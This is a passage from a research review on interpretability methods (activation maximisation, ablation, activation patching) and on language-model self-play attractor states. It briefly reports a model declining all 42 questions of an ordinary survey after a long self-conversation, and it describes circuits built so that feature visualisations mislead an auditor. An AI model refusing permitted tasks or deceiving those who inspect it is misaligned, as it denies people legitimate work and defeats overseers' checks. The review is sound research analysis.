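For Ovis, the average was 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, 0.30 on MedXpertQA and −0.41 on VQA-RAD. With natural logarithms, an average MMMU-Pro question multiplies the probability of the correct answer by about 3.3, while an average VQA-RAD question reduces it to about two-thirds. So the model's mirages on VQA-RAD can't rely much on text that reveals the answer. They could still come from word associations that lead to wrong answers, and such associations would need no internal picture.

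The other evidence for two causes is weaker. GPT-5-mini judged that 98% of the VQA-RAD questions with mirage-like answers require the image, compared with 58% on MMMU-Pro and 50% on MedXpertQA. But it judged the same for 99% of the VQA-RAD questions with non-mirage-like answers, so the 98% reflects the benchmark more than the mirages. Training the probes only on questions that require the image did not improve them, as it should have if mixing the two causes made them less accurate. These probes were right only about 58% of the time. The researchers take this to mean that people and models need images for different things.

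They also found no signal in any model's image encoder. This was inevitable for the matched pairs, because both members of a pair have the same image and the encoder normally processes it without the question. Any false visual content would have to arise later, in the language model, where it is harder to distinguish from verbal associations.

Ben-Levi and colleagues present the two causes as a hypothesis and note that their results are correlational. An "identical answer" is also an imperfect sign of a mirage, because a model that uses an X-ray and detects no fracture may produce the same "no" that it would produce without the image.

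A more direct test would look for the invented content itself, for example with Asadi and colleagues' missing tissue slide, which one model called kidney and another heart muscle. With an open model, researchers could train a probe to distinguish the two tissues on real slides, then apply it when the slide is missing. They would have to record the model's activity before it writes either word, because the word then becomes part of the input. A positive result would still need to be compared with a text-only model, since a question about tissue can activate the concept of a kidney without any picture of one.

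## Synthesised images and deleted components as research tools

Steering adds activity that a network might never produce by itself, and other common research tools have the same weakness. Researchers build images that excite one unit as strongly as possible, or they delete part of the input or internal activity and record what changes. They want to know how the network handles ordinary inputs, but they test it with something unfamiliar, which can affect the result.

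### Activation maximisation

To find out what a unit in an image classifier responds to, a researcher can look for photographs that activate it. Activation maximisation builds an image instead. It usually starts from random noise x and repeatedly changes every pixel in the direction that raises the unit's activity f:

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

Here η is the step size. This procedure is called gradient ascent, and the resulting images are called feature visualisations. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) explains that gradient ascent can generally find only a local maximum, so different starting noise may lead to different images.

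Images optimised to maximise a unit's activity tend to look like static without further constraints. Suppose a unit computes 2x₁ − x₂ from two neighbouring pixels with values between 0 and 1. The gradient is (2, −1) everywhere, so the search pushes the first pixel to 1 and the second to 0, where the unit's activity is 2. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, and values of 0.6 and 0.5 give an activity of only 0.7. The search moves in a straight line away from the training data, as in Hein and colleagues' theorem about confidence, but here the pixel limits stop it.

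Researchers therefore subtract a penalty, called a regulariser, from the unit's activity. *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* (2025) describes penalties on extreme pixel values and on total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. With a total-variation penalty of 1.5 × |x₁ − x₂|, the pair (1, 0) scores 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 and (1, 1) scores 1. The search now produces (1, 1), a smooth bright patch, even though the unit responds to contrast. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) warns that hand-designed regularisers can introduce this kind of bias.

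Newer methods take their constraints from real images. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, guide the search with statistics of the features that real photographs produce, to avoid artefacts and repetitive patterns. Researchers still have to choose which of the resulting images to trust. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) applied feature visualization to a network that predicts brain responses. Repeated searches for a face-selective brain region all produced face-like images, but the clearest face did not have the highest predicted response.

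### Predicting a unit's response from pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether synthesised images help people predict what a network does. Ten participants looked at reference images that activated one channel of the image classifier Inception-V1 very strongly or very weakly, then chose which of two new photographs activated it strongly. They were right 82% of the time with synthesised references, 92% with photographs and close to 50% with no references. They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs than with synthesised images.

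In a second experiment, 23 participants answered correctly 65% of the time with a single synthetic image and 73% of the time with a single photograph. People with experience of such networks did no better than laypeople. Choosing channels known for their clear visualisations made no significant difference either.

Feature visualisations therefore contain real information about a unit, but the test was easy. The researchers wanted participants to do as well as possible, so they took the two new photographs from the extremes of the channel's range. A score of 82% doesn't show that people could rank ordinary photographs that activate the channel moderately. The photographic references also had an advantage, because they came from the same collection as the photographs in the question, so a participant could, for example, match one dog to another. This advantage is mostly fair, though, since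 the reference pictures are meant to help people predict responses to photographs.

### Different paths through the network

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether a network processes a feature visualisation in the same way as the photographs it is supposed to represent. They made visualisations for the final units of Inception-V1, each of which stands for one class, and compared the activity that different images caused in every layer. They scaled similarity so that 0 matches photographs of different classes and 1 matches photographs of the same class. In the first two-thirds of the layers, visualisations scored about 0 against photographs of their own class, so a synthetic "cat" was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as a photograph of an aeroplane would be. The similarity rose only in the last third.

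Geirhos and colleagues showed that someone with access to a network can make its visualisations misleading. They added a small circuit to a unit that responds to feathers. The circuit used a classifier that distinguished photographs from feature visualisations with 99.49% accuracy. It passed on the feather unit's response for photographs and a doughnut unit's response for visualisations. Gradient ascent then produced an image of a doughnut, although the unit still responded to feathers in photographs. Adding such circuits to the entire last layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

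Another version, which needed no classifier, relied on the fact that feature visualisations activate units far more strongly than photographs do. The researchers added units with thresholds that no photograph reached. This made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. Photographic examples can also be manipulated. In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2023) retrained a classifier so that different photographs became the most strongly activating examples for a whole layer, with almost no loss of accuracy.

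A company could in principle use such tricks to mislead an auditor, but Geirhos and colleagues do not know whether this will become realistic. They mainly wanted to show that a unit's visualisation can be independent of its behaviour on photographs. This is possible because two functions can have the same highest and lowest points and differ almost everywhere else. Geirhos and colleagues prove that no rule that uses only those points to predict the unit's response to other images can guarantee a smaller error than always guessing halfway between the highest and lowest values. This holds even if we know that the function is a neural network, or that it is piecewise affine like the ReLU networks described earlier.

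These worst-case results don't imply that visualisations of an unmanipulated network are usually wrong. Borowski and colleagues' participants did much better than chance. The comparison of layers is more troubling because it used an unmanipulated network, but it covered only the final units and one visualisation method. A picture can also show what a unit prefers even if it activates the unit through a different path from natural images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network and form hypotheses, which researchers should then test by other means.

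Neuroscience provides some evidence that these images reveal more than quirks of one network. *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization* (2025) trained a model to predict people's brain scans from a vision network's activity. Images optimised for particular brain regions reliably activated those regions when people saw them. Images that only exploited accidents of the network's parameters would probably have failed this test.

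### Removing pixels and words

Researchers can also find out what a network uses by taking something away. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, show that 26 methods for explaining predictions rely on simulating the removal of part of the input. They trace the idea to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one factor.

It is hard to change only one factor when testing a neural network. A convolutional classifier such as ResNet-50 needs a replacement colour for every removed pixel. A word is easier to delete, but the remaining words form a new sentence with its own meaning. For example, deleting "not" from "the film was not bad" leaves a clearly negative review.

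Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias. In one example, a ResNet-50 correctly identified a photograph of a flatworm. When they blacked out parts of the photograph, the network answered crossword puzzle, jigsaw puzzle or cliff dwelling, depending on which parts they had covered. When they covered a quarter of a photograph, the network's prediction generally had little to do with its prediction for the full image.

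This bias can make an explanation unreliable. LIME, a widely used method, repeatedly covers regions of an image with a fill colour and scores each region by its effect on the prediction. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight different colours. For the ResNet-50, the top-ranked regions for different colours agreed hardly more than randomly chosen regions would. A common test of such explanations is to black out the top-ranked regions and check how quickly the prediction changes. Blacking out LIME's regions changed the ResNet's predictions about as quickly as blacking out random ones, so the test was mostly measuring the effect of black squares.

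Researchers can drop hidden patches from a vision transformer's input instead of filling them with a colour, because attention can combine any number of tokens and each token carries information about its position. Given the same flatworm image, the transformer answered "flatworm" or "sea slug". Its LIME explanations also passed the test that the ResNet's failed, because removing the regions they highlighted changed the transformer's predictions faster than removing random regions. An image with half its tokens missing is still unusual, but dropping tokens adds no false edges or colours.

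Covert and colleagues argue that the only removal method consistent with the rules of probability is to average the model's predictions over the values the missing part could plausibly have, given the rest of the input. The bottom row of the bus table is such an average. For photographs, this requires a second model to fill in the missing pixels, and its mistakes affect the explanation.

### Four kinds of ablation

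Researchers also remove parts of a network's own computation, such as an attention head. Later layers still expect a number from that part, so the researchers run the network and overwrite the part's output. The main options are

- zero ablation, which replaces the output with 0
- mean ablation, which replaces it with its average over a set of inputs
- resample ablation, which replaces it with the output for another input chosen at random
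- optimal ablation, which replaces it with whichever constant keeps the model's predictions closest to the original ones.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose one component of a language model outputs 4 when the subject of a sentence is singular and 6 when it is plural, and singular and plural subjects are equally common. The next layer turns this output, a, into log-odds of 3(a − 5) for writing "are" instead of "is". Damage in the table is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ablated model's predictions from the original ones.

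| Ablation | Value passed on | Probability of "are" | Average damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 or 6 | 0.05 or 0.95 | 0 |
| Zero | 0 | 0.0000003 | 7.31 |
| Mean | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Resample | 4 or 6, at random | 0.05 or 0.95, at random | 1.36 |
| Optimal | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A model that has lost all information about the subject should give the two words equal odds, which would result in damage of 0.50. Zero ablation instead makes the model give "is" a probability near 1 for every sentence, because the next layer never received a 0 in training and its formula treats 0 as an extremely strong sign of a singular subject. Lost information therefore accounts for only 0.50 of the measured damage of 7.31, and the false signal accounts for the other 6.81.

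Resampling gives later layers only values they normally receive, but half the time the value is wrong for the sentence, and the model then treats a plural subject as singular, or the reverse, with high confidence. A replacement value can therefore cause errors even when it is in-distribution for later layers.

The mean works well here, although the next layer never received a 5 either, because the formula is a straight line between 4 and 6. A more complicated layer could respond to 5 in any way, since training never constrained its response there. The mean can also differ from the best constant. If 90% of subjects were singular, the mean would be 4.2 but the best constant would be about 4.39. That value gives "are" a probability of 0.138, which equals the average of the model's original probabilities.

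### Measured effects of the choice

In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) call the false signal "spoofing" and measure it in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. They used sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and Mary gives something to someone, which the model should complete with "John". They ablated each of the model's 156 attention heads and feed-forward blocks in turn. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. All four methods remove the same information, so the extra damage from the other three came from spoofing.

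The choice of ablation method also changed which components looked important. For comparison, Li and Janson replaced each component's output with its output on the same sentence with different names, which removes the relevant information and changes little else. The resulting ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking by optimal ablation, 0.825 with mean ablation and 0.590 with zero ablation.

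A weakness of optimal ablation is that the constant it finds to preserve the model's predictions may work by activating a mechanism the network doesn't normally use. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely for complex tasks, because keeping spare mechanisms for them would waste the network's capacity.

Several newer studies compare zero and mean ablation, usually to check that their own results are robust. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), their effects were almost perfectly correlated in five language models (0.988 to 0.999), but less so in Gemma (0.766) and GPT-2 (0.541). The five models had average activations very close to zero, while GPT-2's often differed from zero. Li and Janson's figure for zero ablation may therefore be unusually bad because they tested GPT-2.

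However, the study replaced units with a single average over all units in all layers. If half of the units stay near 5 and the other half near −5, that average is 0, a value none of them normally takes. The near-perfect correlations mostly show that inserting 0 has the same effect as inserting roughly 0.0001. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026) found similar agreement between replacing a model's weights with zero and replacing them with their overall mean, which was also tiny compared with the weights themselves.

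*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) offers better support for zero ablation because it includes random heads as a control. In Llama 3.1 8B, replacing the outputs of the five heads most important for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, lowered performance by 40.6% when the replacements were zeros and 36.3% when they were mean values. Ablating five random heads lowered it by about 6%. If the drop came only from using zeros, ablating random heads should have lowered performance by a similar amount.

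In other cases the methods give conflicting results. The forum post *zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* describes an informal experiment to find the attention head that controls one SAE feature. Zeroing head 3 reduced the feature's activity by 57%, which made it the obvious candidate, but replacing the head's output with its mean raised the activity by 7%. A researcher who had stopped after the first ablation would have published the wrong head, or at least an unreliable one. However, this is a single small test, and the post's claim that the mean is in-distribution isn't generally true, as the value of 5 in the table shows.

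*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) found a similar problem in methods that predict which components matter. Some gradient-based methods did well when researchers replaced a component's activity with its activity on another input, but much worse when they set it to zero (zero ablation). *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) also found that zero ablation gave more variable results than mean ablation, and used zero ablation only as an additional check.

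No replacement value is neutral for every component. An SAE direction is inactive on most inputs, so setting its activation to zero rarely gives later layers anything unusual. An attention head's output may never be near zero, so zeroing it may give later layers input unlike any they normally receive. Masking Whisper's attention heads was a form of zero ablation, so some of the errors it added on clear speech may have come from the zeros rather than from losing the heads' contributions.

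### Activation patching and hidden pathways

Activation patching replaces part of a network's activity on one input with its activity on another. If the output changes accordingly, researchers infer that they have found where the network stores the relevant information. The inserted values occur in the network's normal activity, but their combination with the rest of the activity may not.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a circle. Suppose all of a layer's natural activity lies within 1 of the centre, (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the circle. They prove that swapping coordinates can produce a point outside any shape except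 a box aligned with the axes.

They then tested three common techniques on real networks: adding the average difference in activity between two classes, replacing activity with an SAE's reconstruction of it, and swapping activity along learned directions. All three moved the activity measurably away from its natural distribution.

Moving activity off its natural distribution doesn't always matter. If the next layer only uses the sum of two numbers, adding 1 to the first and subtracting 1 from the second changes nothing. But moving activity off-distribution can also switch on a part of the network that is normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small circuit with a unit that computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and outputs zero if the result is negative. The unit is off for every natural example of classes A and B. They took one example of B, (0, 0, 1, 0), and added the average difference between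 the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), to get (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then outputs 0.5, which alone changes the circuit's answer to A.

Someone who saw only the answer would conclude that the patch had activated the network's normal mechanism for recognising A. In a slightly larger version of the circuit, the same patch produced A in some contexts and an unrelated class C in others. Testing a patch in only a few contexts can therefore miss its side effects. These circuits are hand-made, and Grant and colleagues did not measure how often the problem occurs in large models.

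### Checks and remedies

Despite these problems, researchers still need to change a network's activity to find out whether that activity affects behaviour. Recordings alone can't show which information a network uses. For example, the robot policies that Jiang and colleagues studied encoded the requested object but usually did not act on that information.

Researchers can reduce the risk by keeping their changes closer to natural activity. *Causal scrubbing* uses resampling instead of zero or mean ablation for this reason. Grant and colleagues added a penalty that pulls patched activity towards the average of natural examples with the intended content. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a mild penalty reduced divergence from natural activity without making the patches less accurate. On artificial data, the penalty cut divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and patches with less divergence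 tended to transfer better to new classes. The researchers caution that reducing divergence makes hidden pathways less likely but does not rule them out.

Another option is to detect unnatural activity after patching. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library, measures the Mahalanobis distance between patched activity and a component's normal activity and flags distances above 2. It treats a flagged patch as harmless if its effect is less than a tenth of the difference between the original outputs.

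Both thresholds are questionable. In 768 dimensions, samples from a Gaussian typically have a Mahalanobis distance of about 28 (√768), so a limit of 2 would flag nearly all natural activity too. A limit based on the distances of held-out natural examples would avoid this. Also, a patch with little effect on one prompt may have a large effect on another, as in Grant and colleagues' larger circuit.

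Developers could also make the replacement familiar during training, as *Knockout* does for inputs. Dropout, a common training method, does this inside the network by randomly setting some activations to zero. Li and Janson note that zero ablation then measures lost information more accurately. But dropout also encourages the network to spread each computation over several components, so that losing one matters less. The measurement therefore describes a different network, in which it is harder to trace a behaviour to any one component.

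## Conversations in which language models supply their own input

In self-play, two copies of a language model talk to each other and generate the unfamiliar input themselves, whereas researchers choose it when they optimise an image or ablate an attention head. A program sends an opening such as "Hello!" to one copy, passes the reply to the other copy as though a user had typed it, and keeps passing replies back and forth. Both copies usually also have a system prompt, a short instruction that stays in place throughout. The models generate the rest of the input.

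Developers train chat models mainly to respond to people, who ask questions, change the subject and end the conversation. In self-play, no person does this, so a slight tendency in the model's replies can build up over dozens of turns.

### Claude Opus 4's conversations with itself

The system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on its tests of the model, describes the best-known example. Anthropic connected two copies of the model and gave them prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90–100% of conversations, they quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They then thanked each other at length. By 30 turns, most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji and blank messages. Anthropic called this a "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it had emerged without intentional training.

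The system card includes word counts from 200 conversations of 30 turns. "Consciousness" appeared in every conversation, 96 times on average, and "eternal" in all but one. Emoji use varied much more. A spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of conversations. It averaged 15 uses across all 200, but one conversation contained 2,725, about nine-tenths of the total. That conversation resembles the loops that Kwon and Zou found in long texts from nearly empty prompts.

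In automated safety tests that gave Claude a task or role, sometimes a harmful one, about 13% of conversations still reached the spiritual state within 50 turns. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kyle Fish of Anthropic about the experiments, reports that this happened even in conversations that began adversarially. But when Anthropic let the models end the conversation, they did so after about seven turns, usually after some philosophical discussion and thanks but before any spiritual content.

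Later Claude models behave differently in these conversations. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of a third-party summary of Anthropic's tests, reports that about half of Claude Haiku 4.5's conversations were mainly about the conversation itself, and 46% of Claude Opus 4.6's were about performativity. Consciousness was the most common topic for Opus 4, at about 35%. This figure seems to count only each conversation's main topic, so it doesn't contradict the earlier 90–100%. *Section 7* of the same summary reports that 55% of Claude Mythos Preview's conversations ended in circular discussion of being unable to conclude.

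### Debates between copies of the same model

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) tested whether different models reach different end states when they discuss the same topic. Two copies of each model debated 20 controversial topics, including zoos, the death penalty and free college. One copy was given reasons to support a position and the other reasons to oppose it. Each debate lasted 20 turns, except those with Claude Opus 4.5, which were limited to 10 because of cost.

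An embedding model turned each message into a vector of 384 numbers. Messages about zoos have similar vectors whoever writes them, so the researchers subtracted the average vector for the topic:

x = e − (average of e over all messages on the same topic)

The remainder, x, mostly reflects how a message differs from other messages about zoos. For each model A, they collected the final messages from all topics and calculated a separation score:

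S(A) = min over B of d²(A, B) / W(A)

W(A) is the average squared distance of A's final messages from their own centre. d²(A, B) is the average squared distance between one of A's final messages and one of B's, and the minimum selects the nearest other model. Scores ranged from 1.50 to 4.08. Ko and Geiping interpret any score above 1 as separation, because the distance to the nearest other model is then greater than the model's own spread.

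But the score can't fall below 1. The average squared distance between two groups always includes the spread of both:

d²(A, B) = W(A) + W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²

where μ_A and μ_B are the two centres. Dividing by W(A) gives

S(A) = 1 + [W(B) + ‖μ_A − μ_B‖²] / W(A)

Suppose two models each have final messages at −1 and 1 on a line, so each group of messages has a spread of 1. The four squared distances between the groups are 0, 4, 4 and 0, which average 2. Each model therefore scores 2 even though the groups are identical.

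A better baseline is the score each model would have if its centre were the same as that of the nearest other model. The third column of the table gives this baseline, calculated from the published spreads. The last column gives the spread across topics at the final turn divided by the spread at the first turn.

| Model | Separation score | Score if centres coincided | Final spread / initial spread |
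|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash | 4.08 | 2.99 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 2.39 | 1.52 | 0.87 |
| Claude Haiku | 2.31 | 1.24 | 1.49 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.05 | 1.50 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus | 1.84 | 1.13 | 2.59 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 1.81 | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.55 | 1.23 | 1.48 |
| Nemotron | 1.50 | 1.19 | 1.51 |

Every model exceeds its baseline. Gemini Flash has the highest score, mainly because its final messages are so alike. With 20 topics, chance differences between the centres would typically add less than 0.2, so the models probably end in different places on average. But their regions overlap a lot. Grouping by model gave a silhouette score of only 0.07 in a two-dimensional projection, on a scale from −1 to 1 that measures how cleanly points divide into groups.

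Two further checks support a difference between models. When both copies had the neutral role of "discussant" instead of opposing roles, each model's conversations still moved towards its own region, although the prompt continued to include a topic and an instruction to contribute thoughtful opinions to an online forum. Repeating some of the debates with three random seeds also led to similar endpoints.

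### Influence between different models

Ko and Geiping also paired different models and measured how far each moved from its own self-play endpoint towards its partner's. If s_A and s_B are the two self-play endpoints on a topic and m is where A ends when it talks to B, the pull on A is

α = (m − s_A) · (s_B − s_A) / ‖s_B − s_A‖²

A pull of 0 means that A moved no closer to B's endpoint along the line between them, and 1 means that it moved the whole way. Claude Haiku had the lowest average pull, at 0.27, and GPT-4.1 nano had the highest, at 0.67, but nano had only one partner, GPT-4o mini, so its score may be a poor guide to how it would respond to other models. Haiku had five partners and moved less than each of them, though the difference between it and Qwen was small enough to be due to chance.

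Some pull toward the partner would appear even if partners had no influence. If a model's self-play debate happened to end unusually far from its partner's endpoint, its next debate on that topic would probably end closer, whoever the partner was. Ko and Geiping didn't estimate a baseline for this effect, but they did for movement in other directions, which was only 9% larger than the normal variation between topics.

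The text of the debates is better evidence of influence. Another model, GPT-OSS-20B, scored each turn from 0 to 1 for traits such as flattery and comments about the conversation itself. Models scored 0.15 higher on such comments when debating Haiku than when debating copies of themselves. In a debate about banning mobile phones, Haiku asked whether the two had really tested their agreement, and Gemini Flash Lite praised the question and began examining the conversation too. Gemini Flash Lite had a different effect on GPT-4o mini in a debate about school uniforms, where the two ended up praising each other and making hardly any new arguments.

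### Spiritual phases in several model families

Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested whether models from other companies reach the state that Anthropic described. They ran five conversations of 60 messages with each of seven models, always starting with "Hello!". Claude Sonnet 4.5 then assigned each conversation to one of six phases:

1. ordinary, task-oriented exchange
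2. reflection on the conversation
3. philosophy
4. gratitude
5. spiritual or meditative language
6. compressed symbols

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B reached the last two phases within the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly remained in earlier phases. The pattern therefore occurs in models from other developers as well as Anthropic, but not in all of Anthropic's models.

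The other models could also get stuck, but on different subjects. In one example, two copies of Grok followed an invented court case about a flood through a series of filings, and repeatedly began their messages with "Let's stay inside the flood docket". Two copies of GPT-4.1 nano started with poetry and ended by offering each other instructions for making a PDF. Both conversations narrowed in subject or wording without any spiritual content.

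The phase labels depend heavily on the judge's instructions, which described the "Spiritual Bliss Attractor" as a documented pattern and asked which phase the conversation was in. Every conversation had to be assigned a phase, so Grok's court case was labeled phase 1 even near the end. The instructions may also have made the judge more likely to find the later phases. A stronger test would have both a judge and people sort the conversations without being told about the pattern. Still, the published excerpts from the four models are plainly spiritual or symbolic, so the phenomenon is not just an artifact of the judging.

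### Amplification from turn to turn

One explanation is that each copy reflects its partner's tendencies back slightly more strongly. Ko and Geiping cite Scott Alexander's essay *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) for this idea. If a trait's strength is multiplied by g at every turn, its strength after t turns is

xₜ = x₀ gᵗ

If g = 1.1, the trait grows by 10% per turn and becomes 1.1³⁰ ≈ 17 times stronger after 30 turns. If 2% of sentences were spiritual at the start, about 35% would be spiritual by the end. With g = 0.9, the trait would shrink to 4% of its original strength over the same period, so a small change in how a model responds to its partner can determine whether a tendency grows or disappears.

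The growth must stop somewhere, because the share of spiritual sentences would pass 100% by turn 42. The formula also doesn't explain why gratitude and spirituality grow rather than other traits, such as disagreement. In Ko and Geiping's debates, agreement rose from 0.28 in the early turns to 0.69 in the late ones on their judge's scale, while rebuttals became less common. But in the neutral discussions, each model's stated opinion settled at its own level instead of moving to an extreme. Amplification could therefore explain some traits, but what strengthens and limits each trait needs a separate explanation.

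### The persona without a person

Ko and Geiping discuss nostalgebraist's essay *The void* (2025), which argues that the assistant character created by post-training is underspecified, so the model fills it in with patterns from its training data. Normally, the assistant responds to a person's requests. Without them, according to this explanation, the model falls back on whatever behaviour its training reinforced most. Two assistants that have learned to be warm, curious and agreeable would be unlikely to disagree or change the subject.

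The differences between models fit this explanation well. Claude Haiku 4.5 talked about the conversation itself in both Anthropic's open-ended tests and Ko and Geiping's debates, despite the different prompts. Lopez-Sola and colleagues found a related tendency when they gave Haiku a survey after its 60-message conversation. It declined all 42 questions, explaining that it would not return to "performing certainty", but answered all of them when given the survey without the conversation. Because the tendency appears in three such different settings, it probably comes from the model.

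Models' internal activity also provides some evidence of drift. Ko and Geiping cite *The assistant axis* (2026), which identified a direction in this activity along which models move away from the assistant persona during long conversations, particularly when they reflect on themselves. This doesn't establish why some models then become spiritual. Running self-play with a base model and with its post-trained version would help separate the effects of pretraining and post-training. Lopez-Sola and colleagues gave a survey and a safety test to both versions of Llama 3.1 70B, but none of these studies ran self-play with a base model.

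### Leakage from the prompt

The "complete freedom" in the prompt may also be less neutral than it seems. Lopez-Sola and colleagues told each copy that it was an AI agent talking to another AI agent, that it could pursue any idea "that calls to you", and that it should engage "authentically". A conversation about what it is like to be an AI is a natural response to those instructions. Most meetings between two AI systems in the text that language models learn from may well be science fiction, so the training-average reading could explain why the conversations begin with philosophy.

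The opening message also has a large effect. Lopez-Sola and colleagues kept the prompt but began three DeepSeek conversations with an arithmetic problem instead of "Hello!". None reached the spiritual phases, while all five that began with "Hello!" did. In this small test on one model, the prompt alone was not enough to produce those phases.

A prompt about freedom or AI also isn't always necessary. Ko and Geiping's prompts asked for a debate and mentioned neither, yet Claude Opus 4.5 moved towards symbolic reflection, with late messages such as "Stillness shared" and "Here." Claude models also reached this state in Anthropic's safety tests, which began with assigned tasks. The prompt probably affects how often and how soon they reach it, but can't fully explain why they do.

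### No way to leave

In most of these experiments, a copy that says goodbye receives another message and has to reply. A farewell often includes thanks, and the reply is often shorter. After ten such exchanges, the copies have little left to write except a word, a symbol or a description of silence. Two observations fit this explanation: Claude Opus 4 ended conversations early when it could stop, and Claude Mythos Preview had circular discussions about being unable to conclude.

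But the early endings do not prove it, because a seven-turn conversation may be too short to become spiritual. Lopez-Sola and colleagues recognised that a long farewell can look like symbolic compression, so they counted a conversation as reaching phase 6 only if it had spent some time in phase 4 or later before its messages became identical. Phase 4 is gratitude, though, which is also common in farewells, so the rule may not exclude all of them. Experimenters could test this by telling the copies that they do not have to reply, or by replacing a goodbye with a new question.

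### Requirements for an attractor

In mathematics, an attractor is a state, or a set of states, that a system approaches from a range of starting points and then stays in. The system follows a rule that turns each state into the next. For example, the rule xₜ₊₁ = 0.5xₜ + 2 has an attractor at 4. Starting from 0, the value moves to 2, 3, 3.5 and so on. If something then pushes it up to 10, it returns through 7, 5.5 and 4.75. The starting points that lead to an attractor are called its basin.

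An attractor can also be a cycle. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) quotes the standard argument that a network with a finite number of states and no noise must eventually return to an earlier state, after which it repeats the same cycle forever. A cycle is therefore expected in such a network, and the important questions are how soon the network reaches it and from how many starting points.

Repeated paraphrasing comes close to this definition. According to Ko and Geiping's summary, *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model keeps paraphrasing its own output, the text settles into a two-step cycle in which the model turns version A into version B and then B back into A. If the model is given only the latest version at each step, that version is the whole state, so a researcher can check directly whether it recurs. The paper attributes the cycles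 to the self-reinforcing nature of next-token prediction. Ko and Geiping also cite a 2026 study that replaced paraphrasing with negation and found that the prompt's wording strongly influenced whether the text converged or kept varying.

A conversation is harder to fit into this framework because each reply is sampled randomly and the history grows with every message, so the exact state doesn't repeat. Researchers can still look for an attractor in a simplified description of the conversation, such as an embedding or a phase, but they have to show that the description settles and that the simplification didn't cause it to settle.

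Ko and Geiping call their regions "attractor-like", which is more cautious than their title. In five of the eight models, the spread across topics grew during the debate, whereas a single endpoint would have shrunk it. Conversations were also still drifting away from their opening topic at turn 20, so the final messages may not be endpoints. The shrinking spread in Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini and Qwen fits an attractor better, although the embedding captures only the similarity of texts, not the full state of the conversation.

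Lopez-Sola and colleagues plotted the phase's rate of change against the phase itself. For the four spiritual models, the rate approached zero at phases 5 and 6, which they interpret as a stable point. But 6 is the highest phase on the scale, so any conversation that reaches it and stays there will look stable. The researchers also found that the second main direction in their embeddings separated spiritual conversations from the rest. It also separated the models from one another, so it may reflect their individual writing styles as well as a shared spiritual state.

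They conclude that the state comes from the dynamics of dialogue, not from a particular model or prompt. The three models that mostly stayed in earlier phases and DeepSeek's arithmetic conversations count against this. The results better fit the more modest claim that some models have a basin that includes many open-ended conversations. One model may have several basins. *Mapping LLM attractor states* (2026), another study that Ko and Geiping summarise, found distinct clusters in DeepSeek-V3 and could predict them from the starting conversation.

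None of these studies reports testing whether a conversation returns to its earlier state after an interruption. Researchers could wait until a conversation has been spiritual for ten turns, insert a question about tax law, and record whether the conversation becomes spiritual again after the answer. They would need to ask the same question in a conversation that had never been spiritual, for comparison. If both became spiritual equally quickly, the model would have a general tendency toward spiritual conversation. If only the first did, the likelier cause would be the old messages still in its history.

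### Belief, style or training habit

The spiritual messages could express what the model represents as true about the world, or they could be a way of writing that the conversation has made likely. Lopez-Sola and colleagues looked for changes in belief by surveying six models before and after self-play. Afterwards, the models rated the world as better, safer, more enticing and more alive. They also agreed less often that mechanisms best explain complex phenomena, and more often that nature is in some sense conscious.

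The beliefs changed in the researchers' sense of "belief", which is whatever helps to predict a model's behaviour. But the models answered the second survey with all 60 messages in context. After pages about unity and stillness, it is easy to agree that "Everything happens for a reason and on purpose", and a model that was only continuing in the same style might give the same answer. The change also shows that the models would not have given the spiritual answers by default. Part of the change appeared when the models received only the framing prompt, without any conversation.

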